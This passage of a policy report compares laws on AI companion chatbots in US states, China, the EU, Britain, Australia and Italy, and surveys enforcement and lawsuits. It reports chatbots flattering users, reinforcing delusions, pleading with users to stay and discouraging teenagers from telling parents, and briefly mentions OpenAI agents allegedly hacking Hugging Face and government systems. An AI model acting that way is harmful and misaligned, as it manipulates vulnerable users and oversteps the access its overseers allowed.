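- **Threats to others.** The parts of Connecticut's and Rhode Island's crisis protocols on threats to other people could apply to a user whose delusion turns violent, but only once the user says so.
- **Other severe crises.** Georgia's and Washington's protocols extend to self-harm related to eating disorders, and Georgia's escalation duty might also cover a breakdown in which the user never mentions suicide.
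- **Adults whose age is unconfirmed.** New York's 2026 law bans flattery, and engagement features that override safety guardrails, unless the operator has established that the user is an adult. In California, operators that do not check ages must keep Adam's Law's two-hour daily limit in place for everyone.

The last of these is the strongest protection, but adults have it only as a side effect of the rules for children. They lose it when they prove their age, and those most attached to a chatbot have the most reason to do so. The letter that state attorneys general sent to companies in December 2025 about delusional outputs created no new legal duty. China's rules, by contrast, address dependence directly.

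### Testing whole conversations

A state could require operators to test their chatbots in long conversations before release and after each major change. In these tests, simulated users would become steadily more dependent, grandiose or paranoid, and the operator would have to fix any problems it found. Adam's Law already requires a risk assessment that covers severe psychological harm to children, so a legislature could extend that duty to adults and require the assessment to cover long conversations.

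Such tests are practical, since Liao and colleagues have already run their 20-turn simulations of suicidal crises on the public versions of companion apps and assistants. A regulator could use the same method to test for delusion or dependence. Testing the finished product matters because an operator's instructions and filters can change how a model behaves.

One objection is that twenty turns is still very short, because real delusions can develop over thousands of messages. Longer tests take more computation because the model must reprocess the whole conversation for every reply, and Tang and colleagues limited themselves to 100 questions of each type for this reason. Testers could reduce the computation by starting from a long prepared history and generating only the last part, but the model would then be continuing from replies it had not written.

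Companies may also train their models to pass the test. If every user in the test is mistaken, a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score but be useless to anyone who corrected a real error. A fair test would therefore include users who are right, and an outside body would keep some scenarios secret.

Deciding what counts as a good reply is harder. Psychiatrists disagree about this even for single messages, and a paranoid user may respond to blunt contradiction by switching to a more agreeable chatbot. A law could avoid most of the dispute by starting with failures that hardly anyone would defend, such as endorsing a plan for revenge, advising someone to cut off their family, or agreeing that strangers are watching them.

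### Publishing measures and watching for heavy use

Operators could also publish figures, such as how often their chatbots confirm a delusion in standard tests and how many people use them for more than four hours a day. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities. Companies currently choose what to disclose. OpenAI reported that compliance with its own rules on delusion, psychosis and mania had risen from 27% to 93% with GPT-5, but Peart and colleagues object that the distress was explicit in the test conversations.

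If each company could set its own definitions, publishing figures would penalise honest companies, because the company that looked hardest for harm would report the most. Automated counts are also unreliable. The software that Moore and colleagues used flagged 133 messages as violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82. A common definition and a human check of a sample would fix much of this, although letting outsiders read intimate conversations is risky even with the names removed.

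A law could also require operators to respond to patterns of use, even when the user has written nothing alarming. If someone's time on a chatbot rose sharply or they began using it for much of the night, the operator could offer a daily limit, a fresh conversation or a less effusive persona. But hours alone are a poor guide to harm. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who had used ChatGPT the most each day benefited no more from giving it up than lighter users did, while those who had used it for the most months or years benefited more. Some heavy users are working, and others are housebound and have few people to talk to. For adults, this evidence seems to support offers they can refuse more than compulsory limits.

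## Rules outside the United States

China's rules on companion chatbots are meant to protect both adults and children from dependence, which no US state's companion law does directly. Most other governments have relied on broader laws about AI, personal data or online content, which only partly cover companions.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Chatbots covered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim measures on human-like interaction services | Those that offer sustained emotional interaction | 15 July 2026 |
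| European Union | AI Act | Any that deal directly with people | Ban on manipulation from 2 February 2025; AI notice from 2 August 2026 |
| Italy | Law 132 of 2025 | Any AI system, for users under 14 | 10 October 2025 |
| Australia | Codes on age-restricted material | Those that can produce sexual, violent or self-harm content | 9 March 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | Those that share users' content, search the web or publish pornography | In stages during 2025 |

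### China's limits on dependence

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. According to a complete Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the measures apply to services open to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins considers the measures unlikely to cover companies operating from abroad (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

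国家互联网信息办公室's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), was broader and covered any emotional interaction, whether or not it continued over time. The final text also excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction. That condition leaves general-purpose assistants in much the same position as in California, because a user can start using one as a confidant without the operator changing anything.

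An operator may not pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Both rules protect users of any age. Under a literal reading, flattery alone does not violate the first rule, so a regulator might have to show that the user became dependent and that their other relationships suffered. That would be hard to prove for one person because most of the evidence linking chatbots to social withdrawal is weak.

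A separate article bars operators from designing the service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. It may be easier to enforce because it concerns the company's aims. An internal target for how many hours lonely users spend with a companion could be evidence of a breach, even if nobody could trace harm to a particular conversation.

The measures also include three more practical rules:

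- The operator must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. If it notices signs of excessive dependence, it must repeat the point in a pop-up or something equally prominent.
- After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users to watch their time.
- When a user asks to leave, whether by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to hold them there.

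The two-hour reminder has the same weakness as its American counterparts, because someone who uses a companion often but briefly may never see it. The exit rule is better targeted, since it covers the pleading and guilt-tripping that De Freitas and colleagues found when users said goodbye, and it also protects adults.

### Emergency contacts, children and older users

The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide, but the final measures do not expressly require this. If a user's mood becomes extreme, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the operator must intervene with suitable help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

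Operators must ask users for these contacts when they register, so the duty covers adults as well as children. Adam's Law in California covers only children and makes an exception where telling a parent would put the child at serious risk. The Chinese article requires operators to protect users' privacy but has no such exception, which could endanger someone whose guardian or spouse is causing the crisis.

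Dropping the requirement for a human to take over probably made the rule workable for services with millions of users, but it removed the person who might have noticed a false alarm. Software could now detect the crisis, write the reply and message a contact such as the user's mother. The requirement that the danger be clear should prevent some mistakes. Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University, quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), described a graded response in which services reply supportively to ordinary risks and alert contacts in more serious cases.

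The rules for children are stricter than those in most US states. Operators may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or another virtual intimate relationship, even with a parent's consent. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other service the measures cover. Operators must identify minors and switch them to a minor mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. They must also let parents receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

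A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors gives some idea of why regulators acted. Xinhua reports that over 60% had used AI and more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. That answer does not establish that a child has stopped talking to friends.

For older users, the final measures require guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. The draft would also have barred services from simulating an older user's relatives. The final text apparently allows a widower to talk to an imitation of his late wife, subject to the general rules on dependence. The government also encourages companionship services for older people. Demand could be very large, since Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that China has 323 million people aged 60 and over, more than half of them living without their children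 at home.

Age is a crude guide to who needs protection. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the measures should also consider users' mental state. They also call for clearer definitions and for separate duties for companies that serve users directly and for those companies' suppliers. Considering mental state would fit the evidence on delusion better than relying on age, since the known cases include middle-aged adults. But to comply, operators would have to collect or infer information about users' mental health, which is among the most sensitive information they could hold.

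### Assessments and penalties in China

Operators must carry out a safety assessment when they launch a service, add relevant functions or make a major technical change. They must also carry one out when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers training data, crisis handling, users' ages, how long they use the service, and complaints. Operators submit a report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews the reports every year and can inspect a company that has skipped an assessment. App stores must check that an app's operator has completed the assessment, and refuse or remove the app if it breaks the rules.

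This system is more demanding than any US state's rules for companions. However, Just Security points out that its assessment has no separate category for dependence, even though that is the main harm the measures address. A company could report hours of use and list its safeguards without measuring how many users had become dependent.

Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. These fines would hardly affect a company with hundreds of millions of users, so the power to suspend registrations or close the service matters much more.

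China also requires operators to keep their chatbots from producing content that undermines state power or offends socialist core values. Companies that must watch for signs of distress therefore also have to police users' conversations for political content. People confide in companions partly because nobody else seems to be listening, so this monitoring is a drawback of the Chinese system, and comparing safety rules alone would not reveal it.

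### What happened after 15 July

The largest companies moved to withdraw user-created characters, the riskiest part of the business, before the measures took effect. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had announced they would remove these characters by 15 July. Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its version on 30 June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them used these characters.

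Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law explained the decision in 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), a report from the video service of the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*. Zhang said the platforms closed the whole feature to be safe because users had created too many characters for them to check whether a supposed work tool had become a companion. Zhang also said that nobody had set a measurable threshold for when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a user's distress requires intervention.

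The closures came with less than two weeks' notice. Just Security describes users mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, and others angry at losing characters they had come to see as lovers. Some parents were relieved. If attachment to a chatbot is strong enough to justify regulation, shutting the chatbot down abruptly is likely to hurt some people. The measures require services to give advance notice before closing, but they set no minimum period and require no support for dependent users.

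Companion chat has continued. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. According to Just Security, Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the company "may" require age verification. In minor mode, the app offers just four characters, all of them tutors, but this limit may not reach children who don't disclose their age.

Many minors do not admit their age. A month after the measures took effect, *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), a report in the *Beijing News* (新京报), described a girl in her last year of junior high school who had four accounts on one companion app, three of them registered as an adult's. The adult accounts mostly offered her romantic stories and had no time limit, while the minor account offered stories about friendship. China's identity system makes it easier to link an account to a real adult, but it does not show who is using the account.

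Regulators have acted against smaller apps, in at least one case after journalists tested the app. In April and May 2026, reporters from 南都N视频 tried several companion apps and found youth modes that a child could skip with one tap and characters that made sexual remarks. The local regulator in Hangzhou then had EchoMe withdrawn from sale for correction, and the app had not returned by 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its whole service. A third, Miaowu, added identity checks but still had sexualised characters after 15 July, including one set up as a 16-year-old girl.

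On 20 July the national regulator announced a four-month campaign on child protection. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reports that the campaign's targets include AI apps whose characters produce suggestive or vulgar content, and that its second stage checks how easily children can leave minor mode. Earlier that month the regulator had published the first results of a wider investigation of AI applications, which began before the companion measures applied. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* says the investigation involved Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others. In a separate campaign in Shanghai, officials had removed 14,000 AI characters, according to a commentator whom 南都N视频 quoted.

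These actions concern sexual content and age checks, which an inspector can verify quickly. None of the reports describes a penalty for making an adult emotionally dependent. The provision on emotional dependence, the most original part of the Chinese measures, is therefore still untested, although it seems to have influenced what the largest companies were willing to offer.

### The European Union's AI Act

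The European Union has no law specifically on AI companions. Its AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. The notice must come by the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and gave some providers more time to mark AI-generated content, but did not postpone the chatbot notice.

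California's rule for adults starts from the opposite presumption, but in practice neither rule might apply to a service that advertises AI girlfriends. The European rule also doesn't require repeated reminders, so it would do little for someone in the second year of a relationship with a chatbot.

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation could have a greater effect. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the aim or the effect, so a company cannot avoid it simply by claiming good intentions. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's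 social or economic situation. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, companionship apps that make users emotionally dependent and encourage addictive behaviour may cause significant harm. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the harm threshold is high. If a companion's message "Don't leave me yet" keeps a user for ten more minutes, the message is manipulative but the harm is hardly significant. A regulator would have a better case if the chatbot did this every night and the user stopped sleeping, but it would still have to show that the tactic caused the loss of sleep. China's exit rule does not require proof of harm, because an operator breaks it by keeping the user in the conversation.

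In a non-binding resolution of 26 November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video platforms, with access from 13 if parents consent. Liao and colleagues mention that in July 2026 the Commission's research service began a study of how young people use chatbots. Any proposal on companions may therefore rest on better evidence than the resolution did.

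### When a therapy bot is a medical device

How European law regulates a therapy chatbot depends mainly on its maker's stated purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. Regulators determine that intention from the label, instructions and advertising. The regulation does not cover software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing.

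In Europe, a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, and software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs certification by an independent body before it goes on sale. A chatbot sold for "stress and self-care" may need none, even if it runs on the same model and has the same conversations. Companies therefore have the same incentive to avoid medical claims that the FDA's rules create in the United States, and Earkick's change of wording after the Illinois ban would make equal sense in Europe.

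Unlike in Illinois, a developer in Europe with good clinical evidence can apply for certification and then sell its product as treatment. The process may be slow and expensive, but it gives the developer a reason to run trials. A device that needs outside certification also becomes a high-risk system under the AI Act, although the 2026 amendments delayed the resulting duties.

Peart and colleagues note that Britain also regulates some digital mental health products as medical devices, including those intended to diagnose or treat a condition. In both places, a general-purpose assistant that someone uses for therapy will usually fall outside device law because its maker never claimed it was for therapy.

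### Italy's action against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed the best-known penalty against a companion app. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Garante was concerned about children and emotionally fragile people. Luka said Replika was not for minors, but it asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not check their age.

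Luka made changes, and the Garante conditionally lifted the block later that year. In a decision dated April 2025 and announced in May, the regulator fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and had no age checks when the block began. It also found the age checks Luka later introduced deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. Luka could challenge the fine in an Italian court, but it is unclear whether it did.

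The case shows that a willing regulator can use a general law against an AI companion. The Garante did not have to prove that Replika had made anyone lonely or dependent, or wait for a legislature to define a companion. But the violations concerned data and age checks, so the decision would not stop a version of Replika with a lawful privacy notice and a reliable age check from behaving in just as clingy a way.

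Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 may use AI systems. The age is the same as in China's measures, but the Italian rule covers homework tools as well as companions. It does not specify how a chatbot should behave once the parent has agreed.

### Australia's codes

Australia regulates what companion chatbots may show to children. Industry bodies draft codes under the Online Safety Act, and companies must follow a code once the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers it. In September 2025, the commissioner registered the codes on age-restricted material, which cover companion chatbots and took effect on 9 March 2026.

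In Australia, services that could expose children to sexually explicit conversation, or to material on self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, must assess that risk and prevent it. Where a service allows such material, it must check users' ages rather than just ask them to click a box. A company that ignores a direction to comply faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

In October 2025, before the codes applied, the commissioner used a different power to send legal notices to four companion companies, Character Technologies, Glimpse.AI (which makes Nomi), Chai Research and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children. Companies must answer such notices, but the notices do not themselves change a product. They are useful because outsiders otherwise know little about a companion app's safeguards beyond what its operator chooses to publish.

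The Australian codes would cover much of what the adults posing as children recorded on Character.AI. But because the codes are mainly about categories of content, they would probably not cover a non-sexual companion that told a 14-year-old every evening how much it had missed him. Washington's and New York's laws name that kind of behaviour.

### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Parliament wrote Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 with social networks, search engines and pornography sites in mind. It can apply to a chatbot service that lets users share what they make with other users, searches several websites or databases, or publishes pornographic content. Character.AI, for example, lets users share the characters they create. Services that publish pornographic content must have effective age checks. In January 2026 Ofcom, the regulator, began investigating the age checks on a companion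 service run by a company called Novi.

A private conversation between one person and a chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. Peart and colleagues report that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions. This matters because most British users seeking support do not use a specialist app. In the Mental Health UK survey, two-thirds of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health had used a general-purpose assistant. In another survey, 33% of 2,028 people in Britain had used assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation.

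The government said in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, but it had not yet done so when Peart and colleagues wrote their paper later that year. The change would require services to deal with content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm, which is close to what Oregon's and Georgia's crisis protocols must prevent. It would not by itself require an assistant to notice a series of hints like those in the Oxford tests, where no single message or reply contained anything illegal.

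### British Columbia's lawsuit

Canada's most prominent action so far is British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in September 2026, seven months after the killings at Tumbler Ridge in the province. The province has to base its complaint on existing law and persuade a judge about a particular set of facts, so the case may take years to settle anything. If the province wins, other companies would have to take account of the ruling even without legislation on chatbots.

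### Where these rules and the US laws differ

A 45-year-old engineer who talks to a chatbot for four hours every night would have more protection in China than in any US state. The operator there would have to remind him of the time after two hours and warn him prominently if it noticed that he was becoming dependent. It could not try to stop him from logging off, and would have an emergency contact to call if he seemed about to harm himself. In the European Union, he might have a claim that the chatbot manipulated him, if he could connect its replies to a serious harm. None of these rules clearly forbids the chatbot from agreeing with him that he has discovered a new law of physics.

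China also regulates products earlier, by requiring a risk assessment that covers every user. Adam's Law will require an assessment before release, but only of risks to children. Chinese users have the right to copy and delete their chat histories, and operators need separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information in them. Most US companion laws contain few rules about what happens to the conversations.

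The US laws are more precise about children and allow more public scrutiny. Washington's list of eight manipulative techniques gives designers much clearer guidance than a ban on excessive pandering. California, Oregon and Georgia make operators publish information about their crisis protocols. China's measures require operators to send safety assessments to officials but not to publish them, so parents and researchers cannot compare apps. Several US states also ban the sale of AI therapy outright, while European law gives developers with enough evidence a way to sell it.

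Just Security argues that the United States should treat dependence as a risk in its own right, for adults as well as children, without copying the Chinese system. The argument is persuasive for the exit rule, because an adult who has said goodbye gains nothing from a chatbot that pleads with them to stay, and a regulator can test for such pleading cheaply. A general ban on inducing dependence is harder to recommend. The Chinese measures gave no measurable way to tell a dependent user from a contented one. The largest companies responded to the uncertainty by deleting characters, and within days some people were grieving over them.

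## Enforcement in the United States

No regulator or court appears to have imposed a penalty under any of the new US chatbot laws by early December 2026. States and families have sued companies, but mostly under consumer protection, negligence and product liability law that long predates chatbots.

### Who can enforce the laws, and what a violation costs

Some of the laws leave enforcement to the state attorney general or an agency. Others include a private right of action, which lets a harmed individual sue.

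| Law | Who can enforce it | What a violation can cost |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher, plus legal fees |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Anyone injured by a violation | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Attorney general and injured consumers | Actual damages, which a court can triple up to $25,000 |
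| New York, 2025 law | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 law | Attorney general; an early version may also have let individuals sue | Unconfirmed |
| Utah, HB 452 | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada, AB 406 | State health department | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Illinois, HB 1806 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation |

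The cost of violating New York's 2026 law is the hardest to estimate. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), a law firm's survey, listed New York among the states whose bills let individuals sue. But the firm wrote it early in the year, about a version of the bill that also barred chatbots from using personal pronouns with children. The signed law's twelve features do not include that ban, so the right to sue may also have been dropped.

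Washington's law relies on the state's general Consumer Protection Act, which lets consumers sue but compensates only injuries to business or property. Parents could perhaps recover a dead child's subscription fees under the act, but they would have to sue under ordinary injury law for the death.

SB 243 does not name California's attorney general as an enforcer. The attorney general could probably still act on a violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

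Agencies have less leverage over technology companies than over the professionals they usually supervise. According to Ceriotti and Fowler's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, the Illinois licensing department investigates suspected violations, and the size of the fine depends on the circumstances. A therapist who breaks the act also risks losing a licence, but an app company has no licence to lose, so the fine is the only deterrent.

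Tennessee's legislature considered a far harsher bill, SB 1493. According to Baker Botts, the bill as proposed would have made it a felony, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or to simulate a human emotional relationship. The provision on emotional relationships could have criminalized the work of most people who build companion apps.

### What $1,000 per violation comes to

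Suppose that during 2026 a companion app in California failed to give break reminders to 10,000 users whom it knew to be children. The total depends on how a court counts:

- If each child counts as one violation, the damages are 10,000 × $1,000, or $10 million.
- If each missed reminder counts and every child missed 30 of them, there are 300,000 violations and the damages are $300 million.
- If only 200 of the children can show an injury and sue, the damages at one violation each are $200,000.

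SB 243 does not specify which count is right. Illinois had the same problem with its law on fingerprints and face scans. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an employer broke that law each time it scanned a worker's finger without proper consent. White Castle estimated that damages for about 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once. California's legislature could have avoided the question by including a similar limit in SB 243.

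A court would probably resist the largest totals. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022) that the sum of many small statutory awards can be so disproportionate that it violates the Constitution.

The smallest total is also realistic, because SB 243 requires an injury, and a child who only missed a reminder may not have one. An app's terms of service may also require users to take disputes to private arbitration individually, which rules out a class action. Children can often void such a contract, but adults usually cannot.

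The penalty under New York's 2025 law depends on how many days a violation lasts, not how many users it affects. A single continuing violation would cost at most about $5.5 million a year and would take 667 days to reach $10 million. For an app with 500 affected users, New York's maximum for a year is much higher than the $500,000 that California's law would produce at one violation per user, but for a product as large as ChatGPT, California's total would be much higher.

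### Why no penalty is on record

The main official step under the new companion laws has been a letter from New York Governor Kathy Hochul to companion companies. It told them that the requirements of the state's first law now applied, when that law took effect in November 2025. No fine, settlement or state lawsuit under that law seems to have followed.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the subpoena is part of an inquiry into an incident in which one of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The subpoena does not concern the chatbot law, though the office adds that it is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

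The lack of reported enforcement is largely due to timing. Only New York, California and Hawaii have companion laws in force, and Hawaii's took effect in July 2026. California's first yearly reports on crisis referrals are not due until July 2027, and Hawaii's not until 2028, so officials do not yet have the figures that might prompt an inquiry. Private suits under SB 243 can cover only what companies have done since 1 January 2026, after both Setzer and Raine had died.

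The therapy laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah have been in force for longer, so late effective dates are a weaker explanation for limited enforcement there. In Illinois, the licensing department mostly waits for complaints, which works reasonably well when a patient has had a bad experience with a counsellor but less well for chatbots. People who like a chatbot have no reason to report it. Those who rely on one too much may not see it as the cause of their problems, and their families might find out only after a death.

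The law also led some companies to change their services or marketing before anyone could fine them. Ash blocked users in Illinois, and Earkick stopped calling its panda chatbot a counsellor.

Companies may still not be complying. In the Singapore-led tests, companion apps rarely referred simulated suicidal users to help. A regulator could repeat those tests with American users in a few days, so the lack of any public action on crisis referrals is less excusable than the lack of action on problems such as dependence, which are much harder to measure.

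### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado is trying to settle some disputes before its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Tobey and colleagues expect the rules that the attorney general proposed in August 2026 to shape enforcement. Under the draft definitions, companies could no longer easily defend themselves by arguing that a chatbot behind a paywall is not open to the public, or that only the retailer of a licensed chatbot carries the duties.

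The word "primarily" is still undefined, so the first case against a general-purpose assistant would probably begin with a dispute over its meaning. If the final rules excluded such tools, as NetChoice wants, the attorney general would have to rely on older consumer law in any case against ChatGPT.

Colorado's attorney general should depend less on complaints than the Illinois department does, because operators must report on their crisis protocols every year. Some violations will also be easy to find. Tobey and colleagues note that the Colorado law restricts chatbots from posing as therapists, other health care providers, dietitians and lawyers. An investigator can test for that in one conversation, as Pennsylvania's investigator did before the state sued Character.AI.

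### Eight states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have so far preferred to police AI products with existing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

In the largest example, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October 2026. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters reporter's view that the suits are the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company.

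The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and imitate compassion, which won their trust. ChatGPT then allegedly reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting children's data.

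The states mainly allege deception. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for an association of privacy professionals, says the core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Deception is easier to prove in one respect than a claim about a death, because the states can point to OpenAI's public statements and do not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. They also do not have to show that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

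The states also bring a riskier claim of public nuisance, alleging that OpenAI endangered the health of residents in general. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a similar claim against an opioid maker in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, civil penalties, damages and the deletion of data. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless the company meets safety conditions. That request comes from a part of the complaints about OpenAI's agents hacking other companies and government systems. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A judge could sensibly order a chatbot to stop telling children to keep secrets, but supervising research on self-improving AI under a consumer statute would be a very different job, and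 including the request could slow down the claims about children.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack. In Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, the company gives several more specific answers:

- ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission.
- The version for teenagers has safeguards meant to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content.
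- Users get break reminders during long sessions, and outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour.
- Nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

The last of these does not rebut the complaints, because an average below 15 minutes could still include a small group of teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours, and they are the most likely to be at risk. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a user counted under learning may also be using it for something else.

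OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said that the company wanted policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A settlement with OpenAI would not bind Replika or xAI, while a statute covers everyone who meets its definition. But the states did not have a statute to use. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed AI companion laws that do not apply until 2027, and Arizona's governor had vetoed that state's bill.

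The states may also have had their recent success against Meta in mind. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial. The suits against OpenAI have not gone to trial, and the courts have yet to decide whether the claims can proceed.

### Florida's suit and the earlier cases against Character.AI

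Florida sued OpenAI earlier, in June 2026. Its attorney general has accused the company of facilitating a deadly mass shooting at Florida State University. He now also wants a new law with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. His campaign for the bill suggests that he sees limits to the existing law he is relying on.

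States took legal action against Character.AI before they did against OpenAI. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children and its handling of their data, and Pennsylvania brought its licensing case in May. Other states had been investigating the company since the 2024 suit over Sewell Setzer's death. By October 2026 they had identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General, though most had not sued. Two years is not unusual for a multistate investigation, but the company ran out of money in that time.

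### The families' suits

Families have relied mainly on negligence, product liability and wrongful death law. They argue that a chatbot is a defective product, or that its maker failed to take reasonable care or to warn users. Damages can far exceed $1,000, but the family has to show that the chatbot helped cause the harm, which is difficult when a teenager was already unwell.

Character.AI and Google settled several of these suits in January 2026, including Megan Garcia's. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, describes them as five wrongful-death cases. That is probably too narrow, because CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also mentions families whose children had harmed themselves. The settlement terms are private. The families avoided years of litigation, but no jury decided whether the company was responsible,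 so later plaintiffs cannot rely on a verdict.

The Raines' suit against OpenAI is still open. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against the company in California, four over suicides and three over psychological harm to people who survived. These cases matter more for the law than the settled ones because OpenAI can afford to fight them to a judgment.

In another group of private suits, plaintiffs argue that a company illegally wiretapped them by recording a chat without proper consent. Baker Botts counted 2 such cases filed in 2021 and 30 in 2025. California's wiretap law allows $5,000 per violation, five times the amount in SB 243. A company can follow every rule on companion chatbots and still violate the wiretap law. Most of the defendants are businesses with a chatbot on their website, such as insurers and dental practices, so these suits have little effect on AI companions.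 But they show how quickly lawyers bring cases when a statute sets a fixed sum and the violation is easy to prove.

### What is left for people with claims against Character.AI

Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. CBS News reported that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy first to high costs and then to potential liabilities from litigation. The lawsuits were therefore not the only cause, though they clearly made the company harder to save.

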